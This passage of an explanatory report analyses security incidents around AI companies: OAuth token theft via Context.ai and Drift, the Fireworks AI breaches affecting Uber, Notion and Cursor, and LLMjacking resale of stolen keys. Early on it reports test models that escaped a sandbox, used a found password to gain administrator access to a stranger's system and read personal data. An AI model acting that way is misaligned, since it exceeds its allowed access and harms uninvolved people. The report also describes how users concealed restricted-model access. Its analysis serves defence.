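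The group avoided prompts about cybersecurity and tried tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice them. A filter for requests to attack software would have missed this use. Anthropic or the vendor might have had more success by comparing each account's activity with the work assigned to it. The group still had access at the time of Bloomberg's report, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

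David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. More users do create more chances of misuse, but a shorter list of partners might have made no difference here, because the group reportedly got in through a firm that evaluated models for Anthropic. Lindner also thought it likely that China already had access, but the only evidence he offered was how easily this group got in.

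Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. In October, however, it disclosed a different supplier failure in its filing for a stock market listing. A company testing models for Anthropic left the models' internet connection on during cybersecurity tests, against instructions, and four models reached real systems outside the test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, citing Reuters, reports that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of a stranger's system and then read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight. The supplier's mistake harmed outsiders who had no contract with either company. A network that blocked outside connections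 by default, whatever the tester's settings, would have kept the models from reaching those systems.

### The Mixpanel breach

Suppliers that never handle an AI company's models can also expose its customers' data. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported a set of customer data.

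The data may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and account or organisation IDs. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data did not include chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, session tokens, payment details or government identity documents. OpenAI first described the people affected as API users. In December it clarified that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site, all of whom it had already notified.

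OpenAI warned about phishing, in which an attacker sends a message while posing as a trusted company. It did not advise anyone to change a password or key, since the attacker had none. An attacker could use the stolen data to identify an employee who uses a firm's OpenAI account, then quote the organisation's ID in a convincing request to log in on a fake page. The employee might then hand over a credential that the original breach had not exposed.

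Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 16 days after discovering the intrusion, and OpenAI told the public a day later. Mixpanel had already told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI does not say when, so it may have known of the breach for much of that period. Until it received the data, OpenAI could not use it to identify the affected users, although an attacker could have begun phishing on the first day. Mercor's contractors waited longer for details. The company emailed them about an incident in early April but did not tell individuals what the intruder had taken until 25 and 26 June, almost three months after the intrusion.

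A contract can require a supplier to report a breach and hand over the affected data within a fixed time, although the supplier may need some of that time to find out what it lost. OpenAI could also have sent Mixpanel less data. An analytics company can count clicks using a random number for each user instead of a name or email address, and only OpenAI would need the list matching numbers to people. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel and tightened its security requirements for other suppliers.

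### What a company can undo by revoking access

The Mythos group used the model by sending requests to machines that Anthropic or a supplier controlled. Either company could have stopped the group by closing an account or narrowing a permission. Nobody has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, although Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline describes the model as "leaked". Revoking access would not have recovered what the model had already produced, so the group could have kept any working attacks on a web browser that it had obtained.

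Stolen weights are a much more lasting loss, because the developer has no account to close. The thief can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and the developer has no logs that would show this retraining. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can fix only its own copies. Hardware costs limit who could run the largest stolen models, but they would not stop a government or a large company. Weights are also at risk at any outside company that stores them, as the October 2026 breach of the model host Fireworks AI showed.

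The Mercor and Mixpanel breaches exposed data about the makers and users of models. Closing the intruder's account stops further copying but doesn't recover the data already taken. Stolen passwords and keys are often the easiest part of a breach to fix, because a company can replace them. Names, faces and identity numbers stay useful to criminals for years. Stolen training methods lose their value more quickly than personal data, as developers move on to better ones.

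Leaked data can also lead to unauthorised use of a model. Bloomberg's source said that data from Mercor helped outsiders use one. A successful phishing email based on Mixpanel's data could do the same. Developers therefore have reason to protect even information that looks harmless, though they cannot give everything the protection that model weights need.

### Protecting the weights

The best-known attempt to describe that protection is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND, a US research organisation, in 2024. They defined five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

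| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' intelligence services in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

The Mythos group would rank low on this scale for skill and resources, but one member reportedly had legitimate access, and insiders belong to level 3. A developer that treated its contractors as outsiders could easily underestimate the protection it needed.

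Common measures for protecting model weights include keeping few copies, limiting who can read them and restricting how fast data can leave the machines that store them. Restricting the speed works because the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte or more. If Lapsus$ did take 4 terabytes from Mercor in about six days, it averaged about 8 megabytes a second, which is no faster than many home broadband connections. An attacker could steal a large model at that speed unless the developer had set a much lower limit or somebody noticed the traffic.

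Developers began to link their security to what their models could do. Anthropic's policy, as updated in March 2025, required new security protections before the release of any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" build chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic had also said it would search its offices for hidden surveillance devices.

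Waiting until release leaves a model's weights open to theft during training. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against such theft. It also warned investors that delays like this could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors. It listed states, hackers working for them and its own staff as possible thieves, who correspond to levels 3 to 5 of RAND's scale.

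A delay that has already happened is better evidence than a promise, particularly when a company reports it in a document it can be sued over for misleading investors. The delay still does not commit the company to a given level of security, and outsiders cannot easily check the result, since publishing the details of a defence would help attackers. The delay also concerned Anthropic's own safeguards. Any copy of the weights held by a cloud company or other supplier needs equally strong protection, because a thief has to steal only one copy.

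## An AI tool connected to company accounts: Context.ai and Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an attacker had come in through Context.ai, a small maker of AI tools, and read some of Vercel's customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, whereas OpenAI had chosen Mixpanel as a supplier and could set terms for it. Vercel's only known connection to Context.ai was a work account that an employee had linked to a Context.ai product.

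### How OAuth works

Such links generally use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) says OAuth lets a third-party application obtain "limited access" to a service, either with the account owner's approval or on the application's own behalf.

Suppose an employee wants an AI assistant to draft presentations from files in Google Drive. The assistant's website sends the employee's browser to Google, where the employee logs in with a password and, if the company requires it, a code from a phone. Google then lists the permissions the assistant has requested, such as reading files or sending email. If the employee approves, Google gives the assistant an access token and a refresh token. The assistant sends the access token with every request, and Google checks that the token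 is valid and covers the request. The access token soon expires, and the assistant uses the refresh token to get a new one. It can do this without the employee present, which suits an AI agent that works unattended. A refresh token often works only together with the assistant's own credential, but someone who breaks into the assistant's servers may be able to take both.

Multi-factor login does not protect these tokens, because Google issues them after the employee has passed the second check. A thief who presents a stolen token never logs in, so Google does not ask for a code. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) warns that OAuth tokens survive password changes and that companies rarely review them after the first approval. Yagub Rahimov, whose company Polygraf AI sells AI security products, says in SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026)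 that such tokens "do not appear in login logs". Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for businesses, does keep a separate log of OAuth activity, but someone has to check it.

One employee's approval of an AI tool can expose their employer because a work account gives access to far more than that employee's own files. The account can usually open documents that colleagues have shared, and its mailbox may contain access keys. Many companies also let staff use the same account to log in to other internal systems.

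### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025 with AI agents that could build documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The agents could also act in a user's other applications, but needed tokens to do so. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted. Vercel (2026) names Context.ai as the origin of the incident but does not discuss those settings, and each company has an interest in emphasising the other's role.

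The usual account starts with a finding by Hudson Rock, an outside security firm, that malware called Lumma Stealer had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, apparently after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. The malware took Google Workspace credentials and keys and logins for several developer services. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* adds that Context.ai had not explained how the attackers first got in. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and lists Context.ai's statement among its sources, but the statement of 19 April does not mention malware. The infection is a likely origin because it came shortly before the break-in and exposed suitable credentials, but nobody has publicly shown that the attacker used them.

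Context.ai reported that in March it detected and stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut the Office Suite down. It learned only on 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too. Closing the servers did not cancel those tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them. If Context.ai had treated every token on the servers as stolen and had them all revoked in March, the attacker would have lost this route, though they could still have used any other credentials they had already collected through it. Mercor's intruder had likewise kept its access after PyPI removed the malicious packages.

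Both companies say that the attacker used Context.ai's access to get into the employee's Google Workspace account. According to Vercel, the attacker then moved to the employee's Vercel account and an internal environment, and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, referred to "a series of maneuvers" but did not explain how the attacker got from Google into Vercel. Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have used a shared login, a credential found in email or files, or another connected tool. Rauch also strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack, because the intruder moved fast and knew Vercel's systems well. Ordinary scripts could explain some of that speed, and Vercel has not published evidence that would show whether AI was used.

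Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* describes the incident as a double supply-chain attack, in which Context.ai provided a route to Vercel, and Vercel a route to its customers. Those customers were even less likely than Vercel to know that Context.ai could affect them.

Trend Micro at first dated the start of the intrusion to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the date to February 2026, about two months before the disclosure. The original date could not have been right for tokens from the Office Suite, which did not exist until a year later. The two months are counted from the malware infection at Context.ai, so the attacker spent less time than that inside Vercel. Trend Micro also withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed secrets across the whole platform.

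At least one stolen key may have been in circulation before Vercel warned anyone. A customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, reported that OpenAI had sent a warning about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is one person's account, and he may have forgotten copying the key elsewhere. Vercel later widened its search and found a few more compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October without giving a total in its bulletin.

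### Why the attacker could read some variables

Vercel customers could mark an environment variable as "sensitive" when they saved it. Trend Micro wrote that Vercel stored unmarked variables unencrypted, but Rauch said that the company encrypts all environment variables, and Vercel's original announcement of the feature, *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, supports his account. Anyone with access to the project could view the decrypted value of an unmarked variable. Vercel supplied a sensitive value to the customer's software but would not display it again, even to the person who had entered it. Encryption protects data from someone who steals a disk, but offers little protection from an intruder who can use the system itself to decrypt it. SecurityBrief UK reported that Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive values.

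Variables were classed as non-sensitive by default, so even a database password counted as non-sensitive unless a developer marked it as sensitive. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables. At that rate, a company with 50 projects would have 500 to 1,500 to classify, and missing one could be enough to expose a customer database.

After the breach, Vercel made "sensitive" the default in its command-line tool for variables used in live and preview versions of an application. By late August, it had replaced that label with a choice between two types, Config and Secret. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, members with access can read a saved Config value, but nobody can view a saved Secret. The change also retired a policy that let companies force staff to make every such variable sensitive. According to Vercel's *Environment variables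 now use Config and Secret types*, the old policy also covered harmless settings that people might need to read. That objection is reasonable, but companies can no longer rely on the policy to catch a developer who saves a password as Config. Neither type protects a secret from malware inside the application, such as the malicious LiteLLM versions.

Customers who replaced their keys after the breach also had to redeploy their applications because, according to Trend Micro, versions already running on Vercel keep the old key until then. They also had to cancel the old key with the service that issued it. Vercel warned that deleting a project, or even the whole account, would not make stolen keys safe.

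### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Eight months earlier, attackers had used stolen OAuth tokens against many more companies. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software firm Salesloft provides for sales enquiries. Companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the firm said an intruder had used its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and taken the tokens. Salesloft did not explain how the intruder had got into the GitHub account.

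In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the thefts for Google. From 8 to 18 August the attacker exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The data included support cases, in which people asking for help sometimes paste credentials. The attacker also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, which ended the thefts from Salesforce.

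Larsen told CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", and The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by September. The number of victims probably lies between the two counts, since Google's includes organisations that the attacker may only potentially have reached. The attack could reach this scale because Drift held tokens for all its connected customers in one place. Tyler McLellan, another of Google's analysts, said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

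Attackers repeated the method in June 2026 at Klue, whose AI platform helps sales teams study competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that someone used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June to add code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue to suspicious activity the next day, and Klue replaced the credentials that morning. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, reports that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including the password manager LastPass. The attackers exported data with automated scripts, so even a response within about a day was too slow for those customers.

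### Limiting what a connected application can do

Google Workspace lets administrators decide which outside applications may connect to staff accounts. If Vercel had required approval, the employee's request would have failed or gone to a reviewer, who would have had good reason to question "Allow All" for a product the company had not bought. This control fits the Vercel case most directly. It would have helped much less with Drift or Klue, which companies used as ordinary business software and would presumably have approved.

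For those products, narrow permissions matter more. A chat agent that records sales enquiries may need to add contacts, but it probably doesn't need to export every support case. An assistant that makes slides can often work with only the files that a user selects. However, the application's developer decides which permissions to request, and a customer may have to accept them or do without the feature. A company can also reject requests that use a supplier's token unless they come from the supplier's own network addresses. Several of the addresses that Google linked to the Drift thefts belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and this rule would have blocked requests from them.

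Short-lived access tokens limit the damage from some thefts. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft for US agencies and their cloud providers, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) recommended that access tokens last no more than an hour. The final version came out on 15 September 2026, according to NIST's *News & Updates*. The draft allowed refresh tokens to last longer, and a thief with a working one can keep obtaining new access tokens. The one-hour limit is therefore most useful once somebody detects the theft, because cancelling the refresh token then leaves the thief with an hour at most. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also recommended tying tokens to a device or a private key so that a copy is useless elsewhere, although this works less well if the attacker controls the server that also holds the key.

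A company can cancel a token only if it knows the token exists. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. An administrator with an inventory of connected applications, including each one's permissions and date of last use, could check for that identifier within minutes. Trend Micro recommends revoking any application that nobody has used for 90 days. Cory Michal of AppOmni, which sells tools for monitoring such connections, told SecurityBrief UK that reviewing a supplier's security certificate is not enough. Vercel could not have learned from a certificate for Context.ai that an employee had connected the application.

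### Unapproved AI tools

Security teams call the use of AI tools without an employer's approval "shadow AI". Vercel has not said whether its employee broke a company rule. The employee may have thought signing up was no different from trying any other website.

Banning AI tools is the simplest response, and it suits companies whose data is too sensitive for any outside service. Critics usually argue that employees who find the tools useful will keep using them through personal accounts or on their own phones. The company then has no logs of this use, cannot check how the provider uses the data, and may not hear about a mistake because the employee is afraid to report it. On this view, an employer does better to approve a few tools with suitable contracts and answer requests for others quickly.

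The argument is convincing for text that employees paste into a chatbot, since no setting on a work account can stop someone from retyping a paragraph on a phone. It is weaker for OAuth connections, because Google can refuse to issue a token for a work account on any device, so employees can't secretly keep using a blocked connection. They could still copy files to a personal account, but the tool would receive only those files, without continuing access to the company's email and documents. A company can therefore block unreviewed connections without banning AI tools altogether. It still needs to offer a usable alternative, or employees will have a reason to copy files to personal accounts.

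## A breached model host and its customers: Fireworks AI, October 2026

Blocking unreviewed connections does not help when the breach happens at a supplier that a company has deliberately given access. Fireworks AI, a model host in California, was such a supplier. Its customers included Uber, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. Intruders got into Fireworks' systems twice in October 2026, and all three customers traced data thefts to Fireworks.

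### What a model host holds

Fireworks runs open-weight models (models whose developers have published the weights) so that its customers don't have to manage the hardware. *Fireworks AI* (Bordeaux, 2026), a profile written for investors, attributes the demand to companies that use existing models but struggle to run them reliably and cheaply. By November 2026 Fireworks had more than 10,000 customers.

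A host can discard the prompt and output of an ordinary request once it has returned the answer, but other services require it to store customer data. A customer fine-tuning a model uploads a dataset, often made from past conversations or documents, and the host also stores the resulting custom weights. A customer with a large batch of prompts may upload them as a file and collect the outputs later. An evaluation job, which tests a model on a set of tasks, may need to call the customer's other services, so the customer stores the keys for those services with the host.

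A host may also hold credentials for storage that the customer controls. Uber and Cursor both shared data with Fireworks this way. The customer decides what to put in the storage and when to close it, but an intruder who steals the host's credential gets the same access as the host.

### Two intrusions and a widening disclosure

Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published its first bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. In a limited number of accounts, the intruder had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs, including customers' API keys and tokens. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) adds that Fireworks had no evidence at that stage of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference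 traffic (the prompts and outputs of ordinary requests).

The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used the provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised workload "that led to additional customer data impact", according to a Fireworks statement quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks says it detected this the same day. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

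On 9 November Fireworks published a longer list of losses, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. It had found that the first intrusion also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Investigators may have found no evidence of this earlier because they had only started looking, so the first bulletin wasn't necessarily misleading. But a customer that took it to mean its datasets were safe would have waited a month before treating them as exposed.

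"Incomplete models" could mean fragments of a model's weights, which are of little use to a thief, or weights saved partway through training, which may run normally. Fireworks had never stored payment card numbers, so the intruder could not take them.

Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models, a business known as LLMjacking. Claims Journal reports that the company linked the group to the early October intrusion but did not say who was responsible for the later one. Fireworks also has not explained how anyone obtained the first internal credentials. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* attributes them to an employee, but Fireworks' phrase, "internal credentials", could equally describe a service account used by a program. The remedy would differ because better login checks for staff do little to protect a program's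 key.

After the intrusions, Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials, removed unnecessary elevated privileges and made it harder to create new credentials. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), it also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for batch jobs and training. This closed a possible route for theft, but it also took a service away from customers whom the breach might not have affected.

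### Uber: valid credentials and silent alerts

Uber had set up a cloud storage environment specifically for Fireworks' work. It contained images of driver's licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. This suggests that Fireworks' models were reading the licences. On 7 October, the day after Fireworks noticed the misuse of its credentials, an intruder used Fireworks' access to copy the data.

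Uber notified 149,346 people of the breach, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, which cites TechCrunch's report on a notice to Oregon's attorney general. Earlier articles gave much smaller numbers because they added up figures from individual states. Cybernews counted 7,870 drivers in three states, and ITPro later counted at least 16,236.

Accounts also differ on where the data was. UA.News places it in Uber's environment "at Fireworks AI", but Uber's lawyer told Iowa's attorney general that the environment was "overseen by Uber's Cloud Security team". The lawyer's statement is the better evidence because it comes from the company in a legal filing. It means Uber could set the permissions and alerts, and probably how long the images were kept.

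Uber had alerts switched on, but none went off. The filing, quoted by ITPro, attributes this to the intruder's use of valid credentials and "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system". An alert that looks for failed logins or unfamiliar accounts will not detect an intruder who uses a supplier's credentials to do what the supplier normally does.

David recommends restricting each supplier's key to known network addresses, which would have blocked some of the requests in the Drift thefts. This restriction may not have stopped the intruder here, because the wording of Uber's filing suggests that the requests went through Fireworks' own systems and so could have come from an approved address. An alert on the number of files read in a day might have worked better, if Fireworks did not usually read files in bulk.

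Uber had applied least privilege in one respect, since the credentials gave no access to its other systems, but the intruder could still read the records of nearly 150,000 people. If Uber had removed each image from the shared storage after a model read it, the intruder would have found only the most recent ones. Uber could have kept any copies it had to keep in storage that Fireworks could not open.

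### Notion: six days to identify the data

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to run classification jobs for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use Notion's AI assistant. The stolen transcripts were connected with Insights. They included users' messages and the assistant's replies, but not the results of any tools the assistant had called.

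Arghire (2026) reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the loss affected fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. The percentage doesn't show how many people were affected, because a workspace can belong to one person or a whole company.

According to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small set of data. An initial analysis indicated that it was synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion nevertheless disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have accessed customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set of data, which included the transcripts.

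Notion was right to disconnect before Fireworks confirmed the loss. Waiting would have left its data with a compromised supplier for another five days. But disconnecting could not bring back the stolen copies. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, which again summarises TechCrunch, connects the theft with the intrusion through the cloud provider. If that is correct, the attackers had probably held the transcripts for nine days before Notion heard anything.

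Most of the transcripts were not labelled with their author or workspace. This makes them less useful to a thief, but Thomas points out in *Notion AI* that the text itself may contain a name or a case number. A thief can also use an API key found in a transcript without knowing who owns it.

### Cursor: from old records to a malicious extension

Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents that write and change software. It had given Fireworks a key to a cloud storage bucket that the two companies used to share data. The bucket contained traces, step-by-step records of what a coding agent and its user did in a session. Most dated from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their data for training. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the traces came from fewer than 0.05 per cent of Cursor's users.

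The key allowed Fireworks only to read the bucket, so an intruder who stole it could not change or delete anything. But some of the traces still contained working credentials. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used these to enter Cursor's online business tools and found archived source code, some customer support data, summaries of conversations and further credentials that users had sent to the support team. The attackers who used Drift's tokens in 2025 had also searched support cases for credentials.

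It is unclear why records of users' coding sessions would give access to Cursor's internal tools. One possible explanation is that Cursor's own engineers used the editor without Privacy Mode and their sessions were among the traces.

Cursor detected the unusual activity through its monitoring, revoked Fireworks' key and replaced the exposed credentials. But the attacker already had another credential that allowed them to place files in Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons for the editor. Aqua Security had made a similar mistake with Trivy.

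On 29 October the attacker used this credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace's cache, the temporary store from which users' editors fetched their downloads. The copies were available for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The attacker did not need to breach Anthropic, whose original extension remained clean.

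At most 5,000 users received the altered versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. The code collected details of the user's computer and tried to install the attacker's key for SSH, a standard method of logging in to a machine remotely. This key would have let the attacker return whenever the machine was reachable. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, an essential step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines, so the attacker could probably enter far fewer than 5,000 machines.

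Expiry dates on the credentials might have stopped this attack early. Traces from 2025 were at least nine months old by October 2026, so a credential that expired after 90 days could have worked only if it came from one of the few newer traces. For users, a three-day cooldown on new releases, of the kind PyPI suggests, would have blocked both malicious versions. An editor could also check that an extension carries a signature that only its developer can produce. The attacker could have altered the cached file but could not have forged Anthropic's signature.

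### Why conversation logs contain credentials

People give credentials to AI assistants for ordinary reasons. A programmer whose database connection fails may paste the whole error message into a chat, including the password. Someone who wants an agent to upload a file may give it the key for the storage account. A coding agent can also pick up credentials without anyone pasting them, such as when it opens a settings file or lists a program's environment variables while debugging. In each case, the session record then contains a copy of the credentials.

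A key-management service limits who can read a key and records each use. A key in a transcript has neither protection, and the person who typed it has probably forgotten it is there. Anyone who can read the transcript for another purpose, such as counting how often staff use an assistant, can also read the key.

Logs are also easy to search. Many API keys begin with a recognisable sequence of characters, so a thief can extract them automatically from thousands of conversations. The theft can be useful even if very few records contain a key. Cursor found exposed credentials for fewer than 0.01 per cent of its customers, but the attacker still used them to reach the extension marketplace.

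A company can use the same patterns to find and remove keys before it stores or shares a log. After the theft, Notion searched the stolen transcripts, revoked the Notion keys it found on 11 November and warned the issuers of other companies' keys a day later, according to Thomas. If it had run that search and removed the keys before sending the transcripts to Fireworks, the attackers would have found far fewer. Classifying a conversation by topic does not require a working key. The search would still have missed some ordinary passwords, because they have no fixed format.

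As with Vercel's projects, deleting a log afterwards does not cancel the keys in it. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* makes the same point.

Keeping no transcripts at all, as some critics of logging would prefer, goes too far for most companies, which use them to investigate faults and misuse. A developer whose agent has deleted the wrong file, for example, will want to know what the agent did. Removing recognisable keys and deleting traces after a few weeks would preserve most of these uses, and would have left little data in Cursor's bucket.

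### Notification and disconnection

| | Uber | Notion | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data shared | Licence images and extracted text | AI chat transcripts | Coding-agent traces |
| Fireworks' access | Credentials for storage overseen by Uber | Files held in Fireworks' systems | Key to a read-only bucket |
| Data theft | 7 October | Probably 24 October | Date not reported |
| Warning from Fireworks | 9 October | 2 November | Date not reported |
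| Disconnection | 9 October | 3 November | Key revoked, apparently before 29 October |
| Notice to people affected | State filings on 10 November | From 9 November | 30 October |

All three companies point to Fireworks, but no public account confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents. Uber's dates fit the first intrusion and Notion's fit the second. The attacker could have taken Cursor's key in either. TecnoAndroid places the Cursor attack in a series of attacks on AI developer platforms that the security firm Wiz calls "Black October".

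Uber and Notion both disconnected within about a day of hearing from Fireworks, but the attackers had already taken their data. Disconnecting faster would have made little difference without an earlier warning. Fireworks knew on 6 October that someone was misusing its credentials, the attackers took Uber's data on the 7th, and Fireworks told Uber on the 9th.

An immediate warning to every customer might have prevented that theft. It would also have alarmed thousands of companies that had lost nothing, and Fireworks may not have known on the first day what the credentials gave access to. A supplier in this position could instead suspend its own access to customers' storage while it investigates. This would stop customers' jobs for a few hours or days, but Fireworks could have done it before knowing whose data was at risk.

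The people whose data the attackers stole learned of the theft later than the companies did. Uber filed its notices with state attorneys general 32 days after Fireworks' warning, and drivers who did not know about the theft had no reason to watch for misuse of their licence details. Notion contacted affected customers one day after it received the final list. Cursor warned users about the malicious extension the day after it appeared, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, but did not explain how the attack had begun until 13 November. Publishing the warning first was sensible, because users needed to check their machines and could do so without knowing about Fireworks.

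David advises companies to practise cutting off a supplier quickly. To do that, a company needs a list of every key the supplier holds and someone authorised to revoke them at night or on a weekend. It must also decide in advance which features it can do without. Notion switched off Insights and stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks, while Cursor moved its model requests elsewhere.

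### Security certificates and no-retention promises

Many buyers ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the supplier's security controls. A thorough audit of a model host might find accounts with excessive privileges. It would not cover the buyer's own storage, so it could not have revealed that Uber's shared environment held too many licence images or that Cursor's traces contained working credentials. An audit may also exclude the supplier's suppliers, such as the cloud provider through which the second intruder reached Fireworks.

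A promise not to retain data covers less than it may appear to. According to 杨, Fireworks says that it keeps no data from ordinary model requests by default, and that it has found no evidence that the attackers obtained prompts or outputs from that service. This can be true even though the attackers obtained Notion's chats. The chats began as prompts and outputs, but Notion later sent them to Fireworks again for classification, and a classification job may store its input as a file.

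Notion says Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain its data, and Infobae points out that Notion does not explain in its notice why the transcripts were in storage. Fireworks may have broken the agreement, or the two companies may have understood it differently. Notion had files to delete on 3 November, so it presumably knew that Fireworks stored some of its data.

Even a perfectly kept promise would not have protected Uber or Cursor, because their data was in storage they had set up themselves and the intruder needed only the credentials Fireworks used to read it. A buyer would learn more by asking the supplier to list every credential it holds and every place it stores files, with a deletion date for each. Notion could then have checked after every classification job that the transcripts were gone.

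## Stolen access to paid models

The group that Fireworks blamed for its October breach steals access to AI models to sell it. The cloud security company Sysdig says it coined the term for this kind of theft, LLMjacking, in May 2024 (an LLM is a large language model). According to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, the thieves Sysdig saw that year mostly wanted to use the models for free. Resale came later, along with a market in which one group steals the keys and another finds the customers.

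### From a stolen key to a subscription

Thieves collect keys through phishing, from public code, with malware such as the poisoned LiteLLM packages, and by breaking into companies that store them. They then need to find out which keys work. A security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr planted decoy Amazon credentials that raised an alarm when used. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that one operator took 53 of them over six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft, on the cheapest text-generating model Amazon sells. A small request to that model is enough to test a key, and few owners would notice the charge on a bill.

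Working keys go into a pool behind a proxy server. The buyer gets a login for the proxy, which forwards each request with one of the stolen keys and switches to another if an owner revokes it. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes an early proxy with 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. The proxy's operators spread the traffic across many keys so that no single owner would see an alarming bill.

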